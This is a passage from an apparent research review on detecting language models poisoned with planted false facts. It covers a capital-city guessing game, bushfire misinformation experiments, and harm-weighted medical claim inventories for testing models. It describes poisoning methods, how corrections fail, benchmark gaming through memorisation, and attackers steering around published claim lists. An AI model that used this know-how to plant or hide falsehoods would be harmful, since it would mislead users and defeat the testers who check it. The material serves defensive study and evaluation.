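Slocum and colleagues used another language model to judge whether an answer fitted the false claim, and left out ambiguous answers. Tian and Rizoiu avoided needing a judge by using a game called *Guess the Capital*. A simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four cities on the board. One card shows the true capital, one shows the false capital from the training text, and six show other cities.

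Each card has a seven-digit binary code that records the answers that would be correct if the card's city were the capital. The program picks the card whose code is closest to the model's answers. Any two codes differ in four places, so a single wrong answer cannot change the pick. If a model consistently treated Berlin as the capital of France, the program would pick Berlin every time.

The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 added false statements per country and gave matched controls true statements instead. None of the training text mentioned the game. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs. The direct probe compares the probabilities the model assigns to the true and false capitals.

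| Model | Direct probe: false capital, poisoned | Game: false capital, clean | Game: false capital, poisoned | Game: correct, clean | Game: correct, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
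| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct probes, but in the game they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. All eight models showed an increase, though in some it was no larger than the usual variation between runs.

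The contrast partly reflects how the two tests are scored. The direct probe counts even a slight preference for the false capital as a complete failure, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every probe with a preference that was close to even. The game's error correction, however, suppresses weak preferences. Only four of the seven questions distinguish the true capital from the false one, and the false card can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or if two do and it wins a tie-break.

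In the smallest Qwen model, a single answer of this kind favoured the false capital 42.4% of the time. If the four answers were independent, the chance that at least three would favour it is

$$4(0.424)^3(0.576) + (0.424)^4 \approx 0.21,$$

which is close to the 21.3% in the table. The calculation is rough, since it ignores ties and the other six cards. It suggests that the program's rule could account for nearly all of the fall from 42.4% to 21.3%, while the fall from 100% to 42.4% comes before the program has picked anything. When the same model had to choose the capital from all eight cities directly, it picked the false one 94.5% of the time. The false fact almost always prevailed when the question was which city is the capital, and less than half the time when the question was whether the capital belonged to a group.

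In related work, Slocum and colleagues found much more use of false claims, possibly because their training documents were varied, whereas Tian and Rizoiu repeated each false capital in five sentence templates. When Slocum and colleagues made their documents more diverse but kept the number fixed, models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models used the claim much more in indirect tasks. A rumour that many people retell in their own words may therefore do more damage than one they copy. Two models could also do equally badly on a direct probe and differ greatly in how often they act on the falsehood.

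The training text also contained a high proportion of false statements, about 35% for the two smallest Qwen models. The largest model, Kimi, has 48 billion parameters but uses only three billion of them at a time. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model's decisions can contradict its direct answers than of how much they would do so in a commercial system.

### Facts that pass the probe

At half that dose, 15 of 33 facts still passed the direct probe in each of the two smallest Qwen models, but the poisoning still affected the game. Tian and Rizoiu played 25 boards for each fact, or 375 for the 15 facts that passed in the smallest model. On 26 of them, the clean model led the program to the true capital and the poisoned model led it to the false one. Two clean models differed in this way on only about three boards. With that background rate subtracted, the shift towards the false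 capital was 6.1 percentage points for facts that passed the probe and 6.6 for facts that failed it.

In this model, passing the probe was almost no help in predicting whether the falsehood affected decisions. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −6.5 to 5.0 points, so the probe could still have some predictive value that the experiment was too small to detect. The strength of the preference was no more reliable a predictor, since its rank correlation with the change in decisions ranged from −0.63 to 0.77 across settings and runs.

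### Restoring the fact without restoring the decision

If a developer discovers a false belief in a model, removing the false text from later training may not help. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models further on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the truth repaired the direct answers. In the main correction experiment, the researchers replaced every true statement about 11 capitals in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's training data with a false one, giving each country another country's capital. They then trained the model on the true statements and gave a clean control model the same correction. They repeated the experiment with different sets of capitals, for three runs in total.

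After correction, the poisoned models favoured the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. The clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. The correction had therefore fixed the poisoned models' answers but made them much worse at the game, where they had previously scored between 81.1% and 93.5%.

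A second experiment added false statements beside the true ones, which is closer to the mix of text on the web. Correction again restored correct answers to direct questions, but the poisoned models' game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and in some runs correction lowered the clean models' accuracy by more. The collapse may therefore happen only when the truth is removed entirely from the training text, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

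The result also comes from only one model and one kind of fact. The researchers began with nine combinations of model and fact type; the fact types included atomic numbers and American postal codes. They stopped six because the models could not play the game well enough even before poisoning. In two of the remaining three, some clean models also lost the ability to play during later training, so there was no reliable baseline for the poisoned models.

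### False belief or damaged skill

The errors suggest that a hidden false belief did not cause the collapse to 10.8%. Models still relying on the false capitals should have chosen them often, but the corrected models did so on only 25 of 825 boards, fewer than the roughly 103 expected from random picks.

The corrected poisoned models had also lost the skill of answering yes-or-no questions, so their answers were close to useless. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. Some questions had the same answer for the true capital and the false one, so it shouldn't have mattered which one a model believed. The corrected poisoned models got 39.1% of these right, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean ones.

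By the definition used here, that is damaged competence, not corrupted knowledge. The poisoning still caused the damage, since the clean controls did not show it. A direct probe would have missed this damage, but the damage is not evidence that the model kept acting on the falsehood.

The uncorrected models give stronger evidence of false belief, at least in the Qwen family. In the smallest model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the true capital from the false one, and rose slightly on questions that did not. Wrong picks also favoured the false capital, which a general loss of skill would not cause. In the poisoned versions of the two smallest models, 33 to 37% of wrong picks landed on the false capital, compared with 14 to 19% in the clean versions and 14% (one in seven) expected by chance.

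Gemma is a weaker case, although its accuracy in the main comparison fell by 26.4 points, more than any other model's. In a separate single run at a lower dose, it got worse on both kinds of question. The false capital accounted for 27% of its errors after false training and 25% after true training. Much of its accuracy loss is probably unrelated to which capital it learned.

Training on true statements can do similar damage. After Tian and Rizoiu trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model only on true capitals, it answered all 12 direct questions correctly but gave no valid reply to any of 768 simple choices between A and B. It repeated a passage from its training text instead. Sutradhar and Roger found a different side effect in models they had fine-tuned on a single false claim. These models became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, while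 their scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks stayed within noise.

Models that nobody has tampered with can also fail to act on what they know. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a model navigate a small maze with one locked door and a key. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

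*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a more dangerous failure. A classifier reading a Qwen model's activations ranked a hazardous medical case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them means little. Still, the activations plainly contained information about many hazards that the answers did not mention.

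A mismatch between a model's answers and its actions is weak evidence of corruption on its own. It is much stronger evidence if an uncorrupted control model doesn't show the same mismatch and the errors tend toward one particular falsehood.

### A story that outlives its number

Most misinformation comes as a story rather than a single word like a false capital, and a model can lose one part of a story and keep the rest. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with the Facebook posts that misreported 183 people facing legal action during Australia's bushfires as more than 180 arrested arsonists. They trained a small model on the posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a much smaller share than in the capital experiments. The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about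 the fires.

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts said that people had been arrested for arson. Models trained on the corrected posts gave three such answers, and those trained on the neutral text gave one. Thirteen of the 15 answers from the false-post models were replies to requests that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183, while others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. A tester searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

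The researchers varied the number and the legal wording separately to find out which part of the posts the model learned the story from. The table shows how often each version produced a claim of arson arrests and how often the number 183, with 12 answers per row.

| Number in training text | Wording in training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 0% |
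| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Models could learn the false arrest story from the wording alone, even when the text gave the correct number. One model correctly reported 24 people but said that police had arrested them for arson. That answer would have been marked correct on a question about how many people were involved.

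Models also kept making wrong decisions after they had mostly stopped giving the exact false number. The researchers asked them how many people the police had charged over deliberately lit fires and checked whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither. The models exposed to the false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies earlier in training and in only three later. But 15 of those 22 replies had changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds, and wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

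The false posts made these errors more common, but such a small model was unreliable about the fires to begin with. At the end of training, models that had seen only neutral text made 68 wrong decisions out of 96, and those trained on the corrected posts made 48. No model in any of the three groups gave the true figure.

The effect on the arrest story also varied between runs, from two of 12 answers to eight, and the study covers only one family of claims. If other claims behave the same way, a model could stop giving a false maximum dose but still treat the drug as safe in large amounts. A question about the exact dose would not reveal that, but a request for advice for a patient in severe pain might.

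## Choosing questions by the harm of a wrong answer

A driving examiner checks whether each learner can do certain things safely, and a learner who runs a red light fails, however well they park. Educators call this kind of test criterion-referenced because it compares a person with a standard on defined content instead of with other people. Most benchmarks are mainly useful for comparing models with one another. A test for corrupted knowledge should be more like the driving test, with questions chosen by how much damage a wrong answer could do.

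Defining a benchmark's content before choosing its questions is already fairly common. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which developers map a set of possible tasks and deliberately pick items from it. But developers can do this carefully without considering which wrong answers are dangerous.

### Exams that a single error can fail

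Most exams are compensatory, meaning that good answers in one area make up for bad ones in another. Some professional exams also fail candidates for certain errors, however good the rest of their work is. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker (2012), in *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors*, describe one such exam for dentists in a group of US states. Candidates fill teeth, perform root canals and fit crowns, and three examiners independently check the results. Most errors only lose points, but a candidate who drills the wrong tooth fails that part of the exam if at least two examiners report it. Test designers call such an error a domain critical error, and some call the item a "killer item". Buckendahl and Davis-Becker compare drilling the wrong tooth to prescribing a lethal dose in a written case.

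Failing candidates for a critical error, whatever their total score, changes who passes. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) analysed a year of results in which candidates failed 31 of 711 procedures, not counting root canals, where every error is critical. In 22 of the 31, the candidate's total score was high enough to pass and they failed only because of a critical error. Candidates who made more minor errors tended to make more critical ones, but the correlation was only 0.38, and for one type of filling it was 0.06.

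Evidence from written exams is mixed on whether total scores reveal dangerous errors. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker cite a 1987 study of an American specialist exam in which doctors who chose dangerous answers also did poorly on the rest, so a low total score gave some warning. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information from multiple choice question assessments* gives a counterexample. Its 330 medical students gave 2,569 wrong answers, 30 of them highly unsafe. Students were highly certain of four of those 30, and one of the four came from a student in the top group of 18. Such students are unusual, but someone who plants a single falsehood in a model deliberately creates the same combination of a high overall score and a confident, dangerous error.

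Buckendahl and Davis-Becker are wary of critical-error scoring because a single item marked right or wrong is very unreliable, experts can overemphasise small parts of their field, and a candidate who fails on one error may bring a legal challenge. In the dental exam, examiners noted 280 critical errors, but a second examiner confirmed only 111 of them. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker recommend calling an error critical only if nobody could correct it in practice. They therefore question failing candidates automatically for an unclear X-ray, since a dentist would probably just take another.

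Some of these objections are weaker for language models. A tester can ask a model about the same dose a hundred times in different words, and wrongly failing a model delays its developer rather than ending someone's career. Overemphasis is still a problem, because someone has to decide which claims are critical.

*The European Diploma in Radiology (EDiR)* describes a milder rule, under which a catastrophic error reduces the score for that case to zero but good work on other cases can still make up for it. That is reasonable for a trainee who will go on learning under supervision, but less so for a model that will repeat the same error to everyone who asks.

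### Building a claim inventory

A claim inventory lists the specific claims in a field that a model must get right and rates the harm of getting each one wrong. The dental exam's developers similarly analyse what dentists do about every five years, and they choose procedures by how common and how critical they are. For medicines, a tester could go through a national formulary and list maximum doses, dangerous combinations and conditions that rule out a drug, then add errors from incident reports.

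The next step is to rate severity. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated harmful medical advice on a World Health Organization scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The rating should apply to each wrong answer rather than to the question. If a model states half the correct maximum dose of paracetamol, a patient may stay in pain, but if it states double, the patient's liver may fail.

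The tester also estimates how often people will ask about each claim and how likely they are to notice an error before acting on it. Keeping these ratings separate from severity is helpful. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation, combines the extent and likelihood of harm in one five-point scale, so its worst score covers both a possible death and a high likelihood of serious harm. Someone who wanted to treat those two cases differently could not tell from the score which one applied.

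For claim $j$, let $s_j$ be the severity, $f_j$ how often people ask, and $n_j$ the chance that a user notices the error. The harm weight is

$$w_j = s_j\,f_j\,(1-n_j).$$

This is the earlier sum for expected harm without the model's error rate, which the test has to measure.

The table applies it to four claims. The severity values come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a medical safety benchmark that weights mild, moderate and severe harm as 1, 8 and 24. The other ratings are invented for the example.

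| True claim | Severity of the likely error | Times asked per 100,000 questions | Chance a user notices | Harm weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults should take at most 4 g of paracetamol a day | 24 | 10 | 50% | 120 |
| People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate weekly, not daily | 24 | 1 | 50% | 12 |
| People can take amoxicillin with or without food | 1 | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| British researchers developed ibuprofen | 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 |

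The harm-weighted score is the total weight of the claims a model gets right, divided by 150, the total weight of all four claims. The next table compares this score with the plain average and with a rule that blocks approval if the model gets any claim of severity 24 wrong.

| Claims the model gets wrong | Plain average | Harm-weighted score | Critical-failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 75% | 100% | Approved |
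| Ibuprofen and amoxicillin | 50% | 88% | Approved |
| Methotrexate | 75% | 92% | Blocked |
| Paracetamol | 75% | 20% | Blocked |

The plain average ranks the model that is wrong about paracetamol above the one that is wrong about two fairly harmless claims. Weighting corrects this, but it gives 92% to a model that tells people to take methotrexate every day, an error that has killed patients. That score correctly estimates expected harm, because few people ask about methotrexate. But it is a poor basis for approval, because the question would come up far more often in a rheumatology clinic than among the general public, and the harm of leaving in a known lethal error usually far outweighs the effort of fixing it.

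The tester can also use the ratings to decide how many questions to write. If the tester divided 40 questions in proportion to weight, methotrexate would get about three. Suppose a corrupted model reveals the falsehood on only 30% of questions about it. If the questions are independent, a set of three would miss it 34% of the time, and a set of 12 would miss it about 1% of the time. So a sensible plan is to give each critical claim 12 questions and divide the remaining 16 by weight. Paracetamol then gets 25, methotrexate 13, amoxicillin two and ibuprofen none.

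A strict blocking rule needs protection against false alarms. With 50 critical claims and 12 questions each, a model gives 600 answers. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of correct answers as dangerous, a perfect model has about one chance in 400 of passing. If a second, independent grader with the same error rate must also mark an answer as dangerous before it counts, the chance rises to 94%. The dental exam requires two examiners for the same reason.

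Even with perfect grading, the rule might block nearly every model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models and found 15 questions on which more than half the models made high-risk errors. All 34 got the worst question wrong, and 33 of those errors were high-risk. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone had tampered with the models. A critical failure is therefore a reason to keep a model away from patients, but it is not evidence of corruption unless similar models get the question right. When every model fails a question, the tester should also check the answer key.

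### What harm weights leave in the average

Several recent medical evaluations weight errors by their consequences, which can noticeably change the results. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) graded three models on criteria that experts had rated from trivial to critical. The models met 80 to 90% of the trivial criteria but 32 to 42% of the critical ones. The study had only five tasks and ten trivial criteria, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

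One dangerous answer can barely lower even a weighted average. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests whether models can spot faulty recommendations for cancer treatment. It gives the most weight, 30 of 100 points, to not approving unsupported therapies. A model that wrongly approves one in 100 such therapies loses 0.3 of those 30 points.

Penalties for wrong answers have a similar limit. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) scores each criterion 1 if the model meets it, 0 if the model omits it and −0.5 if the model gets it wrong. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria scores 90 if it omits the tenth and 85 if it gets the tenth dangerously wrong. The study also reports errors and omissions separately, which is more useful for finding corrupted knowledge than the five-point difference.

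Counting harmful recommendations separately from omissions matters because omissions can be so common that one new harmful recommendation would barely change a combined score. NOHARM is based on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. It lists 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across these cases, and scores a model both for recommending bad ones and for leaving out good ones. Models made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues have good reasons to count omissions, since doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of the cases. But a model that doesn't suggest a blood test probably just gave an incomplete answer, while one that recommends a dangerous dose may have learned a falsehood.

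The simplest remedy is to report the number of dangerous answers. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of advice after back surgery, does this because average ratings may hide rare but important failures. It flags an answer if any of three raters gives it a low score for accuracy or safety.

### Who decides what is severe

Experts can appear to agree about severity while differing considerably. For NOHARM, three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, and their ratings of clearly appropriate and inappropriate actions were concordant 95.5% of the time, meaning that all three fell within a three-point range such as 7 to 9. But leaving out an action rated 7 is a mild harm, 8 a moderate one and 9 a severe one, so doctors with concordant ratings may disagree about whether an error is mild or severe.

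Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy, and they count a harm as severe only if all three doctors do. This is a sensible precaution for a weighted score, in which severe harms dominate, but it is too strict for deciding which claims to test. If each doctor independently has a 70% chance of recognising a severe hazard, there is only a 34% chance that all three will recognise it, but a 97% chance that at least one will. Testing a harmless claim wastes a few questions, but leaving out a lethal one defeats the purpose of the inventory. One doctor's vote could therefore be enough to add a claim to the inventory, and the tester could require stronger agreement before a failure on that claim blocks a model.

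The opposite mistake is to call almost everything critical. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests systems that check medical reasoning, assigns severity by a fixed rule rather than by asking physicians. The rule rates 97% of cases in its evaluation set "major" or "critical", so the ratings hardly distinguish between them. *Estimating Criterion-Referenced Standards for Multiple-Choice Examinations* (Hughes, Schumacher and Wright, 1984) found a related difficulty when it compared four ways of setting a pass mark for a medical exam. Three gave similar and practical results, but a method called Essential Content did not. An inventory may need a limit on how many claims can block approval, so that experts have to choose which ones do.

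The numbers attached to each level are also partly arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because nearby values gave nearly the same ranking of models, not because anyone had measured severe harm as 24 times worse than mild harm. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), another medical evaluation, also checks its rankings under alternative weights. Stable rankings are useful for comparing models, but they don't show that the weights reflect harm. The blocking rule avoids this problem because it only requires deciding which errors are unacceptable.

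### Questions for a single claim

Each claim needs more than one question, because a model may repeat a falsehood in one format and give the right answer in another. Question sets for two of the claims above might include the following.

| Type of question | Paracetamol | Methotrexate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What is the most paracetamol a healthy adult can take in a day? | How often do people take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis? |
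| Reworded | How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets are safe in 24 hours? | My arthritis tablets are methotrexate. Do I take them every morning? |
| Multiple choice | 2 g, 4 g, 8 g or 12 g | Daily, weekly, monthly or only when in pain |
| Open | Explain how to use paracetamol safely. | Explain how to take methotrexate for arthritis. |
| Task that depends on the fact | Advise someone with toothache who has taken eight 500 mg tablets today and wants two more. | Plan a week of tablets for a patient on methotrexate and folic acid. |

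Bean and colleagues point out that human exams rarely repeat a question in several phrasings, but that doing so makes a benchmark more robust because models are sensitive to small changes in wording. Irrelevant details can also affect the answer. When Wu and colleagues changed each case in ten ways that did not affect the correct advice, every model did worse.

The multiple-choice options should include the falsehoods that would do the most harm. Picking 2 g is wrong but safe, and the scoring should reflect that. The tester can ask several models for plausible errors. NOHARM asked eight models for good and bad recommendations in each case, merged duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions, and had physicians review the rest. This finds mistakes that models tend to make, but a planted dose could be any number, so the open question is still necessary. The task matters because a model can state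 the correct limit and still give advice that exceeds it.

### Scoring free text claim by claim

To grade an open answer, a tester splits it into factual claims and compares each one with a reference source. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FAITH that automates this. A language model rewrites the answer as short statements that each link two medical concepts, such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". FAITH then finds the shortest path between the two concepts in a knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the relationships between them. It scores the statement from −1 to 1, based on how directly the path connects them and how closely the relationships along it match the statement.

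FAITH's scores correlated at 0.70 with the ratings of 20 clinicians, although the clinicians rated answers to only 16 questions. They also marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they considered flawed. In 83.6% of these answers, that claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest, so the system is better at narrowing down where an error is than at identifying it exactly.

FAITH's overall score for an answer is the average of its claim scores, so it has the same dilution problem. If 19 claims score 0.5 and a false dose scores −0.5, the average falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. A safety test should use the lowest claim score instead. FAITH also leaves out any claim whose concepts it cannot find in the graph. That is reasonable for an ordinary quality score, but when the omitted claim is critical, the tester should send the answer to a person. A graph of links between concepts is also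 better suited to checking statements such as "this drug treats that disease" than to checking a daily dose limit that depends on age and liver function.

Alber and colleagues used a similar screen on the output of their poisoned models. It caught 91.9% of harmful content and, according to NYU Langone, ran in near-real time on consumer hardware. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its precision as 81.3%, which is good for an automatic method, though nearly one flag in five was a false alarm.

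A much larger share of the screen's alarms would be false in ordinary use, where harmful passages are rare. If half of the test passages were harmful, the published figures would mean that the screen flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one passage in 1,000 were harmful, the screen would raise about 230 false alarms for each harmful passage it caught. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases as one of several layers of protection. The number of false alarms is a reason to use the screen that way rather than alone.

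An inventory makes grading easier because the tester already knows which fact to look for. For paracetamol, the grader only has to work out the daily total and compare it with the 4 g limit. The grader does need to do this arithmetic, because an answer can exceed the limit without mentioning it. For example, two 500 mg tablets every four hours, day and night, add up to 6 g.

General-purpose grading can be too lenient about details such as doses. NOHARM gives half credit to an answer that names the right drug with a different dose or duration, unless the wrong dose matches a listed harmful action. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* bases 30% of its score on how close the answer's overall meaning is to a reference, which one changed digit would hardly affect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checks for risky medical language and treats risky answers that have little to do with the question as most concerning.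 A false answer to a question about dosage would be highly relevant, so it would not fall into that group.

Graders also make mistakes. The language model that grades NOHARM agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But in *IatroBench* (2026), which checks answers for six to eight critical actions per scenario, the grader labelled 329 responses as addressing everything, even though it had recorded at least one missed action in 98 of them. For a blocking rule, a person should read every answer that would fail a model and a sample of those that would pass.

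### When the reference is wrong

A wrong reference answer can make a sound model fail or a corrupted one pass, usually because the answer is out of date. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose and nobody updates the inventory, a model that has learned the new limit will appear to be wrong. The dental exam's five-year cycle would be too slow for drug safety. Each claim needs a source and a date, and the tester should check it again whenever the source changes. Sources may also disagree. For example, some advise less than 4 g of paracetamol a day. The tester can accept any answer within the range of reputable advice and reject only those clearly outside it.

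Someone could also corrupt the reference deliberately. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) describes a benchmark for this threat, in which a language model writes coherent medical evidence that supports a particular wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that FAITH became less accurate when they deleted a random fifth of their graph's concepts, or added random false links equal to a fifth of the existing links. A single false link about one drug would probably not change FAITH's average accuracy enough to notice.

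A language model is also a risky reference because it may have learned the same falsehood as the model it is grading. A short list of critical claims is easier to protect than a graph with 23 million relationships. Two people can check each claim against separate sources, such as the manufacturer's label and a national formulary, and record what they find.

### Adapting to a published inventory

If a tester publishes the inventory, developers will train their models on it. This is partly good for safety, because the listed claims are the ones that most need to be right. But the score then stops being evidence about unlisted claims, and perhaps about how the model uses the listed ones.

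Keeping some questions private helps detect cheating. Wu and colleagues released 30% of the NOHARM cases and kept the rest secret. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the public cases and expert answers in its prompt and trained another to memorise them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the models in the main evaluation showed that gap. The check works well against memorisation. It would be less likely to catch a developer who taught a model the underlying facts in varied ways, though that would also improve the model.

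As with any public benchmark, an attacker can check the list and corrupt something else, such as the dose of a less common painkiller. The tester can make this harder by publishing the rating method and a few examples, keeping most claims private, and adding new claims in each round. Prioritizing claims that are easy to corrupt also helps. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in Alber and colleagues' data set came from unmoderated web sources.

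If the ratings are roughly right, an attacker who avoids the listed claims must use falsehoods that would hurt fewer people or hurt them less. But if the experts have underrated a hazard and left it off the list, avoiding the list steers the attacker toward that hazard.

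## Comparing models and testing the test with planted errors

To find out whether training corrupted a model, the tester has to ask another model the same questions from the claim inventory and compare the two models' answers claim by claim. A dangerous answer from one model does not by itself show that training corrupted it.

### What to compare a suspect model with

The choice of reference model determines what a difference can mean.

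| Reference model | What a difference suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the suspect | Later training changed the claim | Whether the model learned a falsehood or only forgot the truth; any falsehood it already held |
| A clean control | The false text changed the claim | Whether two clean training runs would differ as much |
| An independent model | The suspect is unusual | Whether the suspect is corrupted or just weaker on the subject; any falsehood both models learned |

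Developers usually keep earlier versions of a model, so comparing it with one of those is easiest. The result is easy to misread, because further training on true text can also make a model lose many correct answers. The wrong answers can help distinguish learned falsehoods from forgetting. For example, a model that has learned a false dose should give that same dose each time, while a model that has forgotten the correct dose should not.

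A clean control removes most of the effect of further training, but two clean models also disagree with each other. In their capital game, Tian and Rizoiu subtracted the rate at which two clean models disagreed, and the same correction works for claims. Let $T(X,Y)$ be the share of claims that model $X$ gets right and model $Y$ gets wrong. If $A$ and $B$ are clean and $P$ is the suspect, the excess is

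$$T_{\text{excess}} = T(A,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[T(A,B) + T(B,A)\right].$$

Suppose $A$ is right and $P$ is wrong on 300 of 10,000 claims, and the clean models differ this way on 260 claims on average. About 40 of the 300 failures then need another explanation. The calculation doesn't identify which 40, so the tester still has to test each claim.

### Testing 10,000 claims

If ten of the 10,000 claims are corrupted and each claim gets one test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester should expect about 500 false alarms. Even if the test catches all ten, only about one flag in 51 will be correct.

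Asking more questions about each claim appears to solve the problem. Say the tester collects 20 answers per claim, and a clean model is right 95% of the time but a corrupted one only 30%. If the answers are independent, the chance that a clean model gets 12 or fewer right is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{20}{k}(0.95)^k(0.05)^{20-k} \approx 0.0000029.$$

Over 10,000 claims, that is about 0.03 false alarms. The same cut-off catches 99.9% of corrupted claims. Other cut-offs also work well.

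| Flag a claim if the model is right at most | Expected false alarms in 10,000 claims | Share of corrupted claims found |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times in 20 | 159 | over 99.9% |
| 14 times in 20 | 3.3 | over 99.9% |
| 12 times in 20 | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| 10 times in 20 | 0.0001 | 98.3% |

In practice the results would be much worse, mainly because 20 answers about one claim are not independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge whether an answer agreed with a reference, and repeated each judgement ten times. On the main test set, repeated judgements of the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

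In the extreme case, the clean model in the example would always give the same answer to the same question. If it were right about 95% of claims, it would fail the other 500 all 20 times. With a correlation of 0.5, using Zhang and Martinez's model, the 12-or-fewer rule produces about 520 false alarms instead of 0.03, so the repetitions would gain the tester almost nothing.

Varying the questions should reduce the correlation. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where a model answers one wording of a question correctly and an equivalent wording incorrectly. Twenty wordings therefore give more information than one wording repeated 20 times. But they all test the same fact, so a model that lacks that knowledge may fail most of them.

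Clean accuracy also differs from claim to claim. If a clean model is right only 60% of the time on 100 obscure claims, those claims alone will produce about 58 false alarms. A reference model will probably also score low on those claims, so the tester can flag only the claims on which the suspect model scores much lower than the reference.

Mistakes on different claims can be linked too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern across questions when one model's answers came from independent draws. Patterns appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same set of solved examples. A tester can avoid these patterns by changing both between questions, since one unlucky seed could otherwise make a model look corrupted on many claims at once.

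### When the reference shares the falsehood

Comparing two models cannot expose a falsehood that both have learned, and models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on MMLU. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, versus the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. The rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed.

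Polling many models doesn't reliably solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a test question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If they wrongly accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept a given false statement is

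$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 5% of 10,000 false statements and their errors are independent, they will accept about 25 of the same statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the value Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, the number rises to about 144.

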